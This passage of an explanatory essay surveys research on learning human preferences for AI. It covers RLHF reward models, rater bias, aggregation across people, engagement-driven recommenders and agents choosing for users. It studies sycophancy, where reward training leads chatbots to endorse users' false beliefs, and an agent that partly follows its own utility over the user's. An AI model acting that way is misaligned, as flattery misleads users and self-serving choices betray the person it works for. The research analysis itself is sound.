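Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. With weak training, this happens if agreeing answers have higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Raters can favor agreement in most comparisons without causing this. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, much clearer correction 99% of the time. Its reward is then 0.41 higher than that of each of the nine and 4.60 lower than that of the tenth. If the corrections are equally common, the average difference is −0.09, so weak training makes agreement slightly rarer.

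This calculation assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they don't, the average rewards can favor correction even though the raters' choices, measured the same way, favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. For example, if all actual and predicted choice probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a bias of 0.85 guarantees a higher average reward for agreement as long as the predictions are off by less than 13 percentage points on average.

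Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a chatbot generated several responses and gave the highest-scoring one, generating more responses made it agree with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

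One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. But someone has to identify the false beliefs. Raters' comparisons of answers can't supply that information, and the raters may even share the user's mistake.

Real raters favor agreement less than the poem example suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

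| Data | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.35. Much of this preference is appropriate, because users who are right should be told so. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general.

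*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes another systematic error, in which judgments shift with the rater's state, much as hunger affected what the Amsterdam workers ordered for the following week. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate flattery, because the fault lies in the structure of the comparisons. That is a good argument against collecting more of the same data. But the three collections differ so much on invalid moral claims that whom developers ask, and how, probably matters a great deal.

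### One score for many people

Raters also disagree because they want different things, and the Bradley–Terry model treats this disagreement as noise too. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the model can give each answer any score, it ranks the answers by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, so the ranking depends on which alternatives are available.

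Suppose an assistant can suggest an apple, a banana or candy. Raters prefer the apple to each of the others 55% of the time, and the banana to the candy 68% of the time. The apple wins both its comparisons, but its average win rate is 55% and the banana's is 56.5%, so the banana gets the higher reward. Now suppose the assistant can also suggest the apple in different words, and raters treat the two versions as equal. The apple's average falls to 53.3% and the banana's to 52.7%, so the apple now gets the higher reward, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

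In practice, a reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so misranking one pair may let it fit many other comparisons better. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first.

Even a perfect fit can hide large differences in welfare. Imagine two offices where people choose a peanut bar over an apple 70% of the time:

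- In the first office, everyone gains 0.85 units of utility from having the bar instead of the apple.
- In the second, 80% of people gain 1.95 and choose the bar seven times out of eight. The other 20% are allergic to peanuts, lose 10, and almost never choose it.

A reward model trained on choices from either office scores the bar 0.85 higher than the alternative. But if gains and losses can be compared between people, serving everyone the bar would produce an average gain of 0.85 in the first office and an average loss of 0.44 in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for any noise model in which choice probabilities are not a linear function of utility differences.

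Less noise would not solve the problem, because choices without errors reveal only a ranking, and the worst-case welfare loss grows as choices become less random.

Asking each person more than once can help. If everyone chose between the bar and the apple twice, 58% of people in the first office would give the same answer both times, compared with about 83% in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. In this example, though, it would still be hard to tell whether the allergic people lose 5 or 10, since they would refuse the bar nearly every time either way.

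### Users who watch more than they want

Online platforms often learn from clicks and viewing time, and people may put even less thought into these than into a comparison. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

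In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each video, system 1 takes her straight to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each video, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Each video is worth v on average until system 2 has had enough, and nothing after that. By watching any video, she also gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead.

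On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and p/(1 − p) more that she doesn't. Her net benefit from a visit is therefore

v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)].

If v is 2 and W is 1, this gives:

| Content | p | q | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Harder to resist | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
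| Harder still to resist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would count the second and third rows as equal successes, because visits grow from five videos to eight in both, even though the user is better off in the second row and worse off in the third. In the last row, she would be better off not visiting at all. System 2 foresees this and decides not to open the app, so a platform that keeps making its videos harder to resist may see visits get longer until she suddenly quits.

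Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so any harm to users in their model doesn't come from greed. They suggest using small amounts of additional data to work out whether content appeals to a user's impulsive system 1 or deliberative system 2. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Bernheim would want a reason for that, since he objects to economists automatically siding with the more patient choice.

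### Actual and considered choices

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, avoid giving either system automatic priority. They compare a person's actual choice, D, with D*, the choice she would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Her error is D − D*. They argue that common approaches to choice differ in what they assume about this error:

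- Revealed preference theory assumes that it is zero, or small enough to ignore.
- Nudges assume that it has the same sign for everyone, or at least that its average sign is known.
- Recommender systems assume that it averages zero among people with the same characteristics in the same situation.

Suppose Ana and Ben each save 4% of their pay. After careful thought, Ana would save 10%, but Ben, who is behind on his rent, would save 2%. Ana therefore saves 6 percentage points too little, and Ben saves 2 too much. A default of 6% moves Ana closer to her considered choice and Ben further from his. A recommender system that learns from the choices of people like them will suggest 4% to both, repeating both errors.

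Bradley–Terry training relies on an assumption much like the recommender's. If the pleasant tone of the praise sways every rater the same way, their errors don't cancel. Ludwig and colleagues warn that a system that gets better at predicting behavior may then amplify people's mistakes.

They would rather have AI systems help people reach their own considered choices by explaining options, forecasting consequences and pointing out common fallacies. To check whether this works, they suggest giving a small random sample of users further information, arguments or ways of framing the decision. Someone who has reached her considered choice should be less likely to change it.

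Ludwig and colleagues call this stability test imperfect. A choice can be stable because it rests on a false belief that nobody has corrected, and someone who is nearly indifferent may switch after a slight change of wording without making a mistake either time. Infante and colleagues' Joe, who understands everything about cake and fruit but still leans towards whichever is more prominent, might never pass the test.

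Another possibility is to infer D* from behavior, using what psychologists know about particular mistakes. This requires more precise theories than psychologists usually have. For example, to correct a doctor's diagnoses for the gambler's fallacy, we would need to know how much each additional negative case in a row changes the next diagnosis.

### Whose preferences does an agent follow?

When an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf, its choices may reflect its own preferences as well as the user's. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an agent that, with probability α, chooses as the user would and otherwise follows its own utility function. In both cases, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to that option's positive weight.

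One of Suleymanov's examples has four options and an α of ¾. With snacks as the options, it looks like this:

| | Apple | Banana | Candy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent's own weights | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent's choices from all four | 17% | 21% | 29% | 33% |

If only one set of weights affected the choices, the ratio of apples to bananas would be the same on every menu. But this agent takes four apples for every five bananas when all four snacks are available, and seven apples for every eleven bananas when only those two are. Suleymanov shows that, with at least four options, such changes in the ratios almost always reveal both sets of weights.

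The agent's choices don't reveal which of the two sets is the user's. The agent would choose exactly the same way whether it mostly followed a user who likes dates best or followed a user who likes apples best only a quarter of the time. This ambiguity is much milder than the one in the planner–reward theorem, but only because Suleymanov assumes a particular form for both sets of choices.

Observing the user's own choices usually lets us distinguish her weights from the agent's. The exception is when the agent chooses exactly as she does, because it may share her tastes or merely defer to her. The difference would matter if it later deferred less often. Even when we can identify the user's weights, they describe only what she tends to choose. If she takes candy more often than she would after careful thought, a perfectly compliant agent will too.

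### Instructions or examples

A user can also tell an agent what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 Americans. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, predicted 74% of the new choices when it saw a person's earlier choices and 71% when it saw the instructions instead.

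With no information about the person, the AI agent predicted 65% of choices. Giving it the person's earlier choices added nine percentage points, and giving it their instructions added six. A standard economic model with one measure of risk aversion and logit errors predicted 75%, about as many as the agent given earlier choices. As few as two earlier choices could be as useful as the instructions, provided those choices weren't too easy.

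People seem to have had trouble putting their tastes into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's earlier choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time. People were also poor judges of which approach suited them. When one of the two agents was better, only 56% chose it to act for them, which is not clearly different from guessing.

Instructions also help only if the model follows them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested language models on medical diagnosis. They found significant weaknesses in the models' ability to adopt the preferences users gave them and to accurately describe the preferences implied by their own choices.

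Predicting choices may be the wrong goal, however. Some of Ellis and Huang's lotteries tested for the common ratio effect and similar inconsistencies. If someone writes "always take the higher average payout" and then breaks that rule in the new choices, an agent that follows her instructions loses points, even if she would call those choices mistakes, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did.

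The Amsterdam snacks raise the same problem. If a worker told an agent a week ago to bring fruit but now wants chocolate, an agent following that instruction would fail this test, while one that had watched her on previous afternoons might pass. The second agent would be more useful to a shop deciding how much chocolate to stock. Whether it would serve the worker better depends on which of her choices we trust. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in cases like this.

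### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for most AI systems, even if we could correct for mistakes. They argue that a single reward function leaves out how people construct their preferences from reasons and values, how those preferences change over time and between contexts, and the possibility that people may be unable to rank some options at all.

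Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to maximize a score cannot recognize when options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. Suppose someone cannot decide between two careers. If she thought them equally good, a small pay rise in one would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the pay rise, the careers are incommensurable.

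A Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation. If raters split evenly between two answers, it gives both answers equal rewards, whether the raters find them equally good, cannot compare them, or belong to two groups with strong and opposite views. For minor decisions, this may do little harm. Wang accepts an arbitrary choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not when the choice will shape someone's life.

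Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. The standard for a good assistant might require honest criticism of the dull poem even if 70% of raters choose the praise. The developer then wouldn't have to work out whether those raters were mistaken.

But people still have to choose the standards. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written list of principles used to train a model combines many people's preferences, and that someone has to use judgment when the principles conflict. People may think more carefully about a general principle than about a compliment in front of them, but we can't assume that the principle is what they really want, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants didn't always side with the rules they had accepted.

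Many decisions also depend on tastes that the standards for a role can't settle. A standard for financial advisers can require an agent to explain the risks of an investment, but it can't determine how much risk a particular saver should take. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting that an agent can learn rewards from people for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. An agent that orders office snacks could reasonably learn from the workers' choices, once its designer had decided which choices to count.
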